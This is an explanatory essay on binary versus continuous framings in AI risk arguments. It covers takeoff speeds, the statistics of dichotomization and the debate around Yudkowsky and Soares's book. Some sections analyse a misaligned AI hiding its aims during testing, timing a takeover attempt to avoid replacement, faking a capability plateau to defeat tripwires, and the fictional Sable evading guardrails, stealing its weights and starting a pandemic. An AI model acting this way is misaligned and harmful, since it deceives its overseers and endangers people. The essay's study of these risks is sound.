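# Binary and continuous framings in AI risk arguments

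## What a binary framing is, and when it loses information

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on a very large scale, and some researchers think it could end human civilisation or permanently end human control over the future. Arguments about that risk often use a binary framing, which describes a question as having two possible answers. For example, AI progress will be sudden or gradual, a system is narrow or general, and its aims match those of its developers or don't. A continuous framing describes the same question as a matter of degree along one or more scales, such as how many months the change takes, how many kinds of work a system can do, or how often and how badly it departs from what its developers wanted.

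Both framings can fit the same facts. Water temperature is continuous, yet at sea level water boils at 100°C. A threshold is a point on a scale at which the consequences, or the required action, change. Someone who says "aligned or misaligned" is more often claiming that there is a threshold somewhere, and that all that matters is which side of it a system falls on, than that nothing lies in between. Much of the argument over binary framings in AI risk is therefore about whether a threshold exists and whether anyone would notice a system crossing it.

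### The three pairs

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A hard takeoff is sudden, while a soft takeoff takes years and has large effects along the way. The distinction reached a wide audience in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they argued mainly over the likelihood of a hard takeoff, or "FOOM", and the posts later became a book. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky expected a jump, mainly because of recursive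 self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster.

Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this to a bond. If the owner keeps the interest in a drawer, the money there grows linearly, y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the growth rate depends on current wealth, dy/dt = my, and growth is exponential. An AI that improves the thing doing the improving changes the curve again, and Yudkowsky thought such a process would almost always either peter out or explode. A gentle rise would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow gap that Yudkowsky called the "soft takeoff keyhole". The toy equation dy/dt = y^k illustrates the idea (it is not from Yudkowsky, who distrusted quantitative models here). If k is below 1, growth slows in percentage terms. If k is above 1, y reaches infinity in finite time.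 Growth is steadily exponential only if k is exactly 1.

One commenter called the post a false dichotomy, since m can take any value and no line divides fast from slow. That is right about the equation. But Yudkowsky, replying to another commenter, predicted that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole". This is a forecast that no AI will fall in the middle of the scale, not a claim that the scale has no middle, so arithmetic alone can't refute it.

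Writers also never agreed on where to divide the scale of takeoff speeds. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines three speeds: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The LessWrong wiki's *AI Takeoff* defines two, soft (years or decades) and hard (minutes to months). A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom and hard on the wiki. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later defined a slow takeoff by how fast the world economy doubles, rather than by how long the takeoff lasts. A related term, "discontinuity", means a jump well above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a test score has been rising by 2 points a year and then gains 20 at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity. "Continuous takeoff" is a loose name for a soft takeoff and has no strict mathematical sense, because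 even a hard takeoff can follow a continuous curve, as Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes.

A binary framing can divide AI into narrow AI, which is capable in one domain, and general AI, which is capable in most. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, though definitions differ. *Superintelligence* used human-level ability as a landmark on the way to more capable AI. Yudkowsky had already raised the possibility of a real threshold near that level in *Hard Takeoff*. He noted that chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA but fall far short of human abilities, which "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is fitted, but he conceded that the gap might be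 the sum of many small adaptations. A continuous framing would replace the dividing line with a profile of abilities, or with a single scale such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend, yet people commonly speak of aligned and misaligned systems as two kinds of thing. In 2008, when the term was "Friendliness", Yudkowsky wrote in the comments under *Hard Takeoff* that nobody could predict exactly what a badly designed AI would end up wanting, but that one could predict it would miss the "Friendliness keyhole", a small target in a very large space. *Superintelligence* developed this idea at book length and added the worry that a powerful system with the wrong goals would resist repair. That worry leads to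 the idea of a point of no return, after which humans could no longer correct an AI system's failure. The terms "aligned" and "misaligned" leave out partial alignment, which holds in most situations or for most values, but not all.

### What a cut costs

Psychologists have long tended to measure traits such as anxiety on a scale and then sort people into "high" and "low" groups. Statisticians have worked out, with a short derivation, how much information this loses.

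Let X be a score that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Y be an outcome related to X by a straight line plus noise, with correlation r. Suppose we discard X and keep only a marker D, which is 1 for anyone above a cutoff c and 0 for everyone else. The share of people above the cutoff is p, and the share below it is q.

Because X has mean 0, its covariance with D is just the average of X times D. That is the integral of x times the bell curve from c upward, and this integral comes out as h, the height of the curve at c. The standard deviation of D is √(pq). Dividing one by the other gives the correlation between the score and its own two-way version:

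correlation of X and D = h / √(pq)

Y is related to D only through X, so the correlation of Y with D is r multiplied by the same factor. At the median, h is 0.399 and √(pq) is 0.5, so the factor is 0.798. The square of a correlation is the share of the outcome's variation that the score accounts for (the "explained variance"), and 0.798 squared is 0.637. Cutting at the median therefore keeps about 64% of the variance the score could explain, and cutting anywhere else keeps less.

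| Where the cut falls | Share of cases above it | Correlation multiplied by | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.5 standard deviations up | 31% | 0.76 | 58% |
| 1 standard deviation up | 16% | 0.66 | 44% |
| 90th percentile | 10% | 0.58 | 34% |
| 1.5 standard deviations up | 7% | 0.52 | 27% |

In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, the psychologist Jacob Cohen (1983) calculated how much data is wasted by splitting a continuous scale in two. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 people, a study has a 78% chance of detecting the relation. After a median split the chance falls to 57%, the same as with 50 people and the original scale. Splitting the scale one standard deviation from the mean, which researchers often do to isolate "clear-cut" cases, is equivalent to discarding 55% of the sample.

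MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, show the damage in a single simulated sample of 50. The correlation was 0.30 and statistically significant (p = .03). They split one variable at the median and it fell to 0.21, no longer significant. They split both and it fell to 0.06. In the population the expected result of a double split is (2/π) × arcsin(r), which takes a correlation of 0.40 down to 0.26. (Cohen had simply applied the single factor twice. For weak correlations this makes almost no difference, but it overstates the loss for strong ones.)

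They also describe the loss without statistics, using four people on a scale. A and B are below the median, C and D are above it, and B and C are close together near the middle. After the split, A and B count as identical, as do C and D, and the small gap between B and C becomes as large as the gap between A and D. The split also hides the shape of the relation between the scale and an outcome. If the outcome rises, levels off and falls again along the scale, comparing the two groups' averages won't reveal it.

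A split can also strengthen a correlation by chance. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 people from a population with a true correlation of 0.10, and in 4,126 of them the correlation rose after a median split. A two-way label may likewise seem to fit the history of transformative technologies better by chance, because that history offers only a few cases.

The exact figures in the table don't carry over to AI risk, because the derivation assumes normal distributions and linear relationships, and nobody knows how takeoff speeds or degrees of alignment are distributed. Cohen thought that moderate departures from normality would change the figures only a little, but he had test scores in mind. The pattern in the table seems more likely to carry over. Cuts far from the middle lose the most information, and the pairs in AI risk often have their cut near one end, with "aligned"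 meaning something close to perfect and "misaligned" covering everything else.

### People make the cut unprompted

A researcher who runs a median split deliberately divides continuous data into two groups. In *The Binary Bias*, Matthew Fisher and Keil (2018) tested whether ordinary people do something similar in their heads when they sum up evidence, using six studies with a total of 1,851 participants.

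*Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, describes one of the studies. Fisher and Keil randomly assigned 605 people to a topic involving scientific reports, eyewitness testimony, social judgements or consumer reviews. Each person saw 17 claims about how two things were related, some strong and some weak, for instance that a medication made hunger 2 times more likely, or 4 times less likely. They then picked the rating that best captured their overall impression. Fisher and Keil compared these ratings with an "imbalance score", the number of positive claims, strong and weak alike, minus the number of negative ones.

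Such a count could mislead. Suppose there are nine claims of "2 times more likely" and eight of "4 times less likely". The imbalance score is +1, which leans towards more hunger. But each fourfold decrease is two halvings, so the claims add up to nine doublings and sixteen halvings, and the evidence as a whole points towards less hunger.

Participants' summary ratings followed the imbalance score, though participants also relied on whichever claim came first. Two further online studies found the same tendency when people read bar charts, pie charts, dot plots and verbal descriptions, and it appeared again when they judged menu prices or which factories emitted more carbon dioxide. Fisher and Keil report that other statistical features of the material do not explain the effect. They suspect that people use a mental shortcut to process a lot of information quickly.

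The bias isn't total, though. Fisher, Newman and Dhar, in *Seeing Stars* (2018), found that shoppers tend to sort customer ratings into good (4 and 5 stars) and bad (1 and 2) and make too little of the difference between a 4 and a 5. But Ocean (2023), in *Weighting ratings*, found that people judging products relied mainly on the average rating and were hard to dissuade from using it. Ocean's estimates still showed a binary element, with all ratings above two stars sending a roughly equally positive signal. So people do use graded information, at least when somebody has already summarized it in one number. AI risk has no such number, and none of these experiments dealt with AI. It is a guess, if a fairly natural one, that somebody weighing a dozen conflicting expert opinions on takeoff would similarly count how many experts are on each side.

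### When a split loses nothing that matters

All of the above assumes that the outcome changes smoothly with the score. If the outcome is instead a step, with no effect below the median and the full effect above it, the two-way marker predicts it perfectly. A straight line fitted to the graded score then has a correlation of only 0.798 with the outcome and explains 64% of the variation. If the step is at the 90th percentile, the line explains 34%. In both cases, the line misses exactly as much of the variation as a two-way marker split at the same point would miss if the outcome rose in a straight line with the score.

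Statisticians disagree about when to split a continuous variable into categories. David Streiner, in *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002), accepts splitting when the variable is highly skewed or its relation to the other variable is not a straight line. Cohen allowed that a split variable can correlate better than the original when the relation is a step function. But he thought step functions uncommon in the behavioural sciences, and even then preferred to keep the full scale and fit a curve. For data analysis, Cohen's advice seems better, because a flexible curve fitted to enough data will show the step if there is one. But there are no data on past superintelligences, so a person who posits a threshold in that case is relying on an argument about mechanism.

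Such mechanisms exist in other fields. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky gave the example of a pile of uranium bricks. Each added brick changes the pile slightly, until one more makes each fission trigger more than one further fission on average, and the reaction grows by itself. *Voir La Vie Sans Rose-Colored Glasses* (2025), a paper on whether bilingualism sharpens the mind, cites sea turtles as a biological example. Incubation temperature varies continuously, and warmer nests typically produce more females, but every hatchling is either male or female.

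A split can also be harmless because the decision has only two options. Say a company must either release a model or not. Release brings a benefit of 1 if the model is safe and a harm of 100, on the same scale, if it is dangerous. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, release makes sense when 100p is less than 1 − p, or roughly when p is under 1%. Estimates of 0.1% and 0.5% lead to the same action, so a label that merges them loses no information the company needs for this decision.

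The binary framing loses no information for that company. A second company facing a harm of 20 should release if p is under about 5%. If p is 3%, the two companies should act differently, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can be right for both. The estimate should stay graded until someone has to make a yes-or-no decision. *Voir La Vie Sans Rose-Colored Glasses* describes much the same process as standard in mathematical models of choice, where continuous amounts of evidence build up and only the final response is categorical.

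### Ten units of effort

The shape of the curve matters most when a limited resource has to be divided. Suppose a research group has ten units of effort and two separate safety problems, and wants to solve as many as it can.

In one version, the chance of solving a problem is the square root of its share of the ten units, so each added unit raises the chance by less than the one before. Putting five units into each problem gives each a √0.5, or about 0.71, chance of being solved, for an expected 1.41 solutions. Putting all ten into one problem guarantees that it is solved but leaves the other unsolved, for a total of 1, so the group should spread its effort.

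In another version, solving a problem takes at least 8 units, and anything less achieves nothing. Splitting the units five and five, which was the best plan in the previous version, now solves neither problem, while splitting them eight and two solves one.

Spreading resources out is better when each unit does less good than the one before it, and concentrating them is better when each does more. A smooth curve can have either property, so a continuous framing doesn't always favour spreading out. If the chance of success is the square of the share instead of its square root, the curve is still smooth, but five and five gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while ten and nothing gives 1. When the chance equals the share, every division gives 1 and the choice makes no difference.

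Suppose nobody knows where the threshold for each problem is, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 units. The chance that x units suffice is then x/10. This chance rises in a straight line even though each problem has a threshold, so every division of the ten units gives the same expected number of solutions. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere from 6 to 10, a five-five split again solves nothing, eight and two gives an expected 0.5 solutions, and ten and zero gives 1. Knowing that a threshold exists is much less useful for planning when nobody knows where it is. A binary framing seems to commonly mislead when people have a sound argument for a threshold and then plan as though they also knew its location.

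The best choice also depends on the goal. If failure on either problem would be fatal, solving only one doesn't help. In the square-root version, splitting the ten units evenly gives a 50% chance of solving both problems, assuming the two are independent, while putting all ten into one problem gives no chance. With thresholds at 8, the group can't solve both however it divides ten units, and its best move is to find six more.

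The shape of a growth curve also changes the answer. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In the worst case, growth comes as a sudden step, and whoever gets there first can take everything. Suppose one project starts at 2 and its rival at 1. If both double every year, the ratio stays at 2 to 1. If each grows at a rate equal to the square of its own size, then after 0.4 of a year the leader is at 10 and the rival at about 1.7, a ratio of 6 to 1. Neither kind of growth involves a jump, so someone who asked only "sudden or gradual?" would miss the difference.

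### Three tests for a two-way split

For any such pair, it matters whether the payoff changes sharply at some point, relative to how fast people can react. Jan Kulveit, in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), draws a true step next to a very steep curve and argues that the two are fundamentally different, because on the curve people can learn from the systems in between. A commenter replied that the difference disappears in practice once the change happens inside the "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The equivalent here is the response cycle, the time needed to notice a failure, find a remedy and put it in place. If that takes three months, a change that unfolds over a day is effectively a step, and one that unfolds over five years is a slope. Whether a given curve counts as a step therefore depends on how quickly the institution facing it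 can respond.

A binary framing also loses information when a decision that looks like yes or no has options in between, as many do. A company can release a model to a hundred testers, with some abilities switched off, or six weeks later. Each of these is the right choice for some range of risk, and a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" isn't enough to choose between them. When there are only two options, as when a regulator must grant or refuse a licence, a binary framing loses little information that matters to the decision, as long as the threshold is set at the level of risk where the decision changes.

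The last is whether the pair bundles variables that can vary separately. Commenting on the 2008 debate, Econlib, an economics site, contrasted a "gradual and decentralized" arrival of superintelligence with a sudden one that brings a large first-mover advantage. This contrast combines speed and concentration, but it is logically possible for a fast takeoff to happen across fifty companies or a slow one inside a single company. Kulveit observes that people who assume a jump in one variable tend to assume jumps in the others, until they think in two categories, with weak, narrow, honest systems before the jump and strong, general, deceptive ones after it.

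Correlated variables make this worse, as MacCallum and colleagues show with a second simulated sample, of 100 cases. Two predictors correlated at 0.50, but only the first had any effect of its own on the outcome. In an ordinary regression, the second predictor's coefficient was 0.00. When they split both predictors at the median, the second acquired a statistically significant effect (p = .02). This happened because the "high" group on the first predictor still contained a lot of variation, and the second predictor, being correlated with the first, accounted for some of it. Someone who sorts imagined futures into fast or slow, and into concentrated or dispersed, could similarly blame concentration for a danger that comes entirely from speed, and then spend years trying to reduce concentration without reducing the danger.

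## The case for a sharp line between correctable and fatal failures

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that one threshold in AI development matters far more than any other. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls the periods on either side of the threshold Before and After. Before the threshold, AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, so people survive its failures and can repair it. After the threshold, an AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed.

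The argument goes like this:

1. Some future AI will be able to take over the world if it tries.
2. If that AI turns out to be misaligned, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.
3. An AI that can take over has a reason to try which weaker AIs lack.
4. So no test on a weaker AI reproduces the conditions that matter.

Alignment methods therefore have to work the first time, in conditions that nobody has been able to test. This argument does not depend on AI developing quickly. If a failure kills everyone, nobody is left to respond to it, however gradually people built the AI that caused it.

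The line combines two abilities that an AI could gain at different times, the ability to evade correction and the ability to kill everyone. An AI that copies itself onto servers its developers can't find is beyond retraining, though it may be far from able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares treat either ability as enough to prevent the usual trial and error from working.

### Why some AI could take over

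*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and summarizes its reasons for expecting superintelligence at some point. Some companies are openly trying to build it and would profit from success, AI could automate AI research, and no law of physics keeps silicon below the level of brains. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would then lose any conflict with it, as a cavalry regiment from 1825 would lose to a modern army. Chips switch far faster than neurons fire, an AI can copy itself in minutes, and it might use science that people haven't discovered yet.

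Kraus replies that intelligence isn't the same as power. A moderately superhuman AI could take a long time to develop new weapons, and it might face billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents. These points seem to bear more on how capable an AI would have to be to overpower them than on whether any AI could. Better defences raise the level of capability at which failures become fatal, but they remove that threshold only if they keep pace with every later system.

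### The mock dictator

The book's online supplement uses the example of a co-worker called Bob to explain the problem with testing. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well. But he had nothing to gain by abusing his pretend power, because the townspeople were watching and could beat him up or deny him the job. A real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament. Bob would behave well in the town whether he was decent or scheming, so you can't learn from the trial which he is.

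Trial and error removes only the alignment methods that visibly fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of methods produce an AI that is safe in all conditions, 30% produce one that behaves well only while it has no chance of winning, and 60% produce one that misbehaves in tests. Discarding the methods that fail raises the odds of picking a safe one from 10% to 25%. More testing of the same kind won't raise the odds further, because the remaining bad methods pass every time. In practice, an AI produced by one of those methods might occasionally misbehave in tests, and each case developers caught would improve the odds, so much depends on how well a scheming AI can hide.

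Developers might try to fool the AI into thinking it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could work, given a good enough theory of how the AI thinks. Researchers could then read its internal states, or build a simulation that puts it in the same state as a real opportunity would. But the theory has to be right about that state, and it can't be fully tested until the opportunity is real. The AI's mind may also change a great deal as it grows more capable or designs its own successors.

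So far the argument shows only that alignment methods must carry over to untested conditions, not that they will fail to. Chapter 10 of the book, "A Cursed Problem", draws on engineering to argue that they will fail. As Kraus recounts, defects in space probes often appear only after launch, when the probe is out of reach. Reactions in a nuclear reactor can escalate faster than operators can respond. Computer security has to hold against any odd case that an intelligent attacker might find, and with a superintelligence the attacker could be the system the engineers are trying to secure.

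Kraus objects that analogies can point either way, since nuclear weapons grew out of lethal explosives and today's AI out of fairly harmless chat assistants. Some probes also work, and the online supplement concedes that engineers sometimes get things right on the first try when they have strong theories and robust tools. The authors are pessimistic because AI researchers have neither. The book describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted", since training adjusts billions of numbers and nobody can tell from them how the system will behave. The step from "untested" to "likely to fail" depends mostly on this premise about poor understanding, which is a claim about the present state of a science and could change.

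### Why gradual progress doesn't remove the line

Jan Kulveit, in *Continuity Assumptions*, names thirteen points in Yudkowsky's 2022 list *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that he says depend heavily on a discontinuity. A commenter disagreed about several of them, arguing that even in a slow takeoff, there comes a day when an AI first becomes able to kill everyone. The previous day's model may have been only slightly weaker, but it couldn't do this. Developers also have to train and test the new model somewhere it can't kill everyone, then release it into a world where it can.

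Soares had already played down jumps within a single system. In remarks collected in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Soares gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero's learning curve had no great jump, but it was much steeper than that of the earlier AlphaGo, whose design the developers had taken apart and rebuilt. If a redesign steepens the curve like this near the line between correctable and fatal failures, the systems in between may exist only briefly, in the middle of a training run.

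The book's main story also starts with an AI well short of superintelligence. The AI, called Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, when it finishes training. According to Kraus's summary, it gets around its safety guardrails, steals its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a superintelligence only after that, so people lose control to an AI that is better than they are at many things but still far from superintelligent.

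Skill at mathematics is poor evidence of how close a real AI is to the line, because Sable's success depends on hacking, stealing and going unnoticed. It also depends on the people in the story being very passive, which Kraus finds implausible. Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. Greater vigilance would make Sable's route harder, but a later AI might still be able to take over despite it.

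A small calculation shows how a steady rise in ability can lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a misaligned AI's chance of a successful takeover goes up by one percentage point a month. It cares only about succeeding eventually, and a failed attempt ends its hopes. Each month there is also a chance r that its developers replace it with a model that has other goals. If its chance is now p, trying at once is worth p, and waiting a month is worth (1 − r)(p + 0.01). Trying becomes the better choice when

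p > 0.01 × (1 − r) / r

If r is 2%, the AI appears to behave well for four years, then makes its attempt when its chance of success reaches about 49%. If r is 5%, it tries at about 19%, so it will probably fail and give everyone a warning. If r is 1%, it waits until its chance is 99%. If it expects its replacement to share its goals, it loses nothing by being replaced, so it waits as long as waiting helps.

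The AI's behavior changes abruptly even though the chance of success changes gradually. Whether people see failed attempts beforehand depends on how patient the AI is, which nobody knows for systems that don't exist yet. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, and Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, both expect gradual progress to leave more room for learning than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

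### Which threshold comes first

If AI also strengthens defences, it might never reach the point where a failure would be fatal. A reply in the discussion of *Continuity Assumptions* suggested steering towards a future in which no single AI can ever kill everyone. No single AI can do so today, and that might stay true as AI improves.

The commenter who had disagreed with Kulveit agreed that this would be desirable but doubted that it was realistic. For each kind of attack, AI that can protect everyone would have to come before AI that can kill everyone. People with AI help would need defences against nanobots before a hostile AI could build nanobots, and safeguards against being tricked into nuclear war before an AI could trick them. The same goes for plagues, attacks on the power grid, ecological collapse, hijacked military hardware and information warfare.

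Defence could lose these races for several reasons. It may be harder than attack. Some defences need worldwide cooperation and real sacrifices to counter a threat that is still hypothetical. Defenders have to obey laws that a rogue AI can ignore. Defenders may also not trust their own AI. Protecting nuclear weapons from hacking could mean giving an AI full access to the computers that control them, or at least to their source code, and the commenter couldn't imagine military officers agreeing to that.

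How bad this is depends on how many races humanity can lose and still survive. The commenter thought it could probably survive losing any one of them except the race over nanobots. Suppose each of the seven defences has a 90% chance of arriving in time, independently of the others. Humanity's chance of surviving is then 48% if it must win every race, and about 80% under the commenter's rule. The 90% is made up, and the races aren't really independent, because distrust of AI would hold back several defences at once. Even so, the argument doesn't depend on a jump in AI ability, only on an unlucky order, so it is harder to answer by pointing to smooth trends.

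In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes made much the same case at length. He doubted that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He thought the remaining options were drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying for protection on friendly AGIs that people couldn't correct.

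The order also matters for alignment research, because many people hope that AI will help solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help researchers look inside AI systems, but they think an AI able to find a full solution would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to have useful ideas and still aligned enough not to kill anyone. Neither side has measured how capable an AI must be to help solve alignment, or how capable it can become before it is too dangerous to trust, so both are guessing.

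### From the pivotal act to an international halt

Suppose dangerous AI does come first, and one careful company builds a safe one. The world is still in danger, because a less careful company may build an unsafe one six months later. Yudkowsky concluded in his 2022 list that the careful company would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The standard example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. Yudkowsky offered it to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be, not as a plan.

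Another claim on the list was that no AI weak enough to be safe by default could perform such an act. A company would therefore need an AI whose failure could be fatal, and would have to align it on the first attempt, which is nearly impossible according to the rest of the argument.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, raised a practical objection in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. If a laboratory were known to be planning to burn the world's GPUs, its rivals would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake and would hurry to get there first. Planning for a sharp line could therefore speed up the race towards it. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether they would one day turn an AGI against the company.

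The case for a pivotal act also assumes that attack is easier than defence. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that if nanotechnology could defeat a nanotechnology attack as easily as launch one, building defences would make at least as much sense as striking first. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* applies the same reasoning to pauses, which become less necessary if AI favours defenders. However, it notes that attackers have often had the advantage, since they need only one of the many weak points a defender must secure.

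By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to prevent superintelligence. Their book proposes an international treaty to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to it. MIRI says its Technical Governance Team helped with the draft. Like a pivotal act, the treaty is meant to stop everyone, but it doesn't require anyone to build a dangerous AI first, and it replaces one company's secret plan with an open agreement between states. Malo Bourgon of MIRI discussed the idea in May 2026 in Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*

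Believing in a line doesn't by itself require stopping now, since companies could go right up to the line and stop if everyone knew where it was. The book responds with an analogy in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

Whether the climbers should be reassured by their safe climb so far depends on what they believed at the start. If the fatal top rung is equally likely to be any of the next ten, the first step carries a risk of 1 in 10, and after five safe steps the next carries a risk of 1 in 5. If instead every step has the same unknown risk, and any value for it seemed equally likely at the start, five safe steps lower the estimated risk of the next step from 1 in 2 to 1 in 7. Yudkowsky and Soares reason in the first way because they expect the danger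 to get closer as AI becomes more capable, a belief that the ladder illustrates but gives no evidence for.

### What the authors are sure of

MIRI's *Resources for Part II* says that the Sable scenario "isn't a prediction". Any detailed path is unlikely because the probabilities of even plausible choices multiply to a small number. The outcome can still be easier to predict than the path if many paths lead to it. Yudkowsky and Soares are also unsure of the timing, and Kraus notes that they spend little effort on forecasting it. So evidence against Sable's particular route, or against superintelligence arriving soon, does not refute their main claim.

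They are far more confident about the outcome. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Scott Alexander recalls in *Book Review* that when MIRI was asked why anyone should fund it over other AI safety groups, it answered "moral clarity". He says most people in the field, himself included, were uncertain and confused.

That confidence depends on two claims besides the existence of a line. The first is that an AI beyond the line would want to take over. The book supports this mainly by analogy with evolution, since natural selection favoured reproduction but humans ended up craving ice cream. Kraus answers that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run clever tests and make changes. The second claim is that imperfect alignment would be nearly as deadly as none, which is part of the dispute over partial alignment.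 The call for a halt also requires that defences won't arrive in time and that nobody can tell how close the line is.

Kraus argues that the authors never explain why they expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to be fatal. Their argument doesn't need a break in ability, because a slightly stronger AI can face a very different choice. But without one, it is harder to defend their confidence that alignment methods will fail once AI is strong enough to be fatal. If the last AI that people can safely test is nearly identical to the first one that could kill them, much of what they learned from testing might still apply.

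## The case for continuity, and whether it gives more than one attempt

In *Continuity Assumptions*, Jan Kulveit argues that much of the disagreement about AI safety depends on whether people expect a true step or only a very steep curve. He thinks evidence rarely changes their minds, because their preference for one or the other comes from a lifetime of doing mathematics in a certain way, and clever people can fit most new facts to it. Paul Christiano wrote at length about continuity in 2018 and debated Yudkowsky in late 2021, and Kulveit saw very little progress between them.

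People with a binary view tend to sort AI systems into the first two columns below. The third column lists the systems that a continuous view adds.

| Before the jump | After the jump | In between, on a continuous view |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that can't reason far from their training data | General systems whose abilities carry over widely | Systems that reason generally, but within tight limits |
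| Weak systems that won't kill anyone and won't help solve alignment | Strong systems that could solve alignment but kill everyone by default if misaligned | Systems slightly superhuman in some field and still bad at planning to kill everyone |
| Systems that may be misaligned but can't hide it well | Systems that deceive people too well for anyone to notice | Systems that try to deceive people and do it badly |

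Once people assume a jump in every row, hardly anything they learn from systems before it seems to apply to systems after it.

People can practise on the systems in the last column. In Kulveit's example, developers train a large model with roughly the methods of 2022 and keep testing it on "tripwires", tasks that tempt it to deceive or betray them. If skill at deception rises continuously, the model can't go from lying badly to killing everyone in one training step. At some point it tries to deceive its developers and fails. They catch it and slow down or halt. They then have a real case on which to test remedies, and evidence to show people who doubted that it could happen.

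One commenter asked what good this would do if an AI went from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. The same commenter expected people to squander even two years, but thought thirty would change the situation. Kulveit answered that the developer still chooses whether to keep training past human level, and could stop in time with a fast enough check on the curve. Another commenter pointed out that a misaligned AI might fake a plateau at about human level until it was far beyond it, much as animals play dead. That seems the more serious problem, because tripwires measure deception by watching what the model does, and a good enough deceiver can make that measurement unreliable.

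Kulveit also distinguishes progress over calendar time from progress per unit of learning. The jump from AlphaGo to AlphaZero looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort instead of dates. But people need calendar time to notice and fix problems, so gradual progress per unit of learning helps them little if a company can do all that learning in a weekend.

### Smaller steps, but more of them

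Kulveit writes that "continuity does not imply safety". People could align each human-level system almost perfectly and still end up powerless, in a world they no longer understand. Or they could successfully pass on early 21st-century moral values that turn out to be badly confused. He also expects a continuous takeoff to make today's intuitions less reliable, because politics and ordinary life would have time to get strange before the most dangerous systems arrived.

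Continuity makes it possible to align AI in stages. People align an AI about as capable as they are, that AI helps them align a slightly more capable one, and so on. Leo Gao, in *leogao's shortform*, grants that current systems are mostly aligned but still expects this process to fail. He argues that progress on alignment is harder to verify than progress on capabilities, so at some stage a model will be able to build its successor but not align it.

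Suppose the climb takes ten steps, each with a 5% chance of an alignment failure that nobody catches. The chance of reaching the top safely is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. With steps half as big, the climb takes twenty. If halving a step also halves its risk, to 2.5%, the overall chance is still about 60%. If it cuts the risk to a quarter, the chance rises to about 78%. Continuity therefore makes the climb safer if small steps are disproportionately safer than big ones, or if people catch and repair failures between steps. Gao's point about verification is a reason to doubt that they would.

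### The charge that the book is binary

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restarted the argument in September 2025. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Boaz Barak (2025) agrees with them that good intentions won't make AI safe, but calls their viewpoint very "binary" and argues that reality is much more continuous. One of his examples is their contrast between systems that engineers craft and AI systems, which companies "grow". Microsoft Windows has tens of millions of lines of code, accumulated over decades. Nobody fully understands it, which is why people still find security holes in it, yet Microsoft can shape it and customers can use it. Barak adds that AI developers have much more control over their models than parents have over their children.

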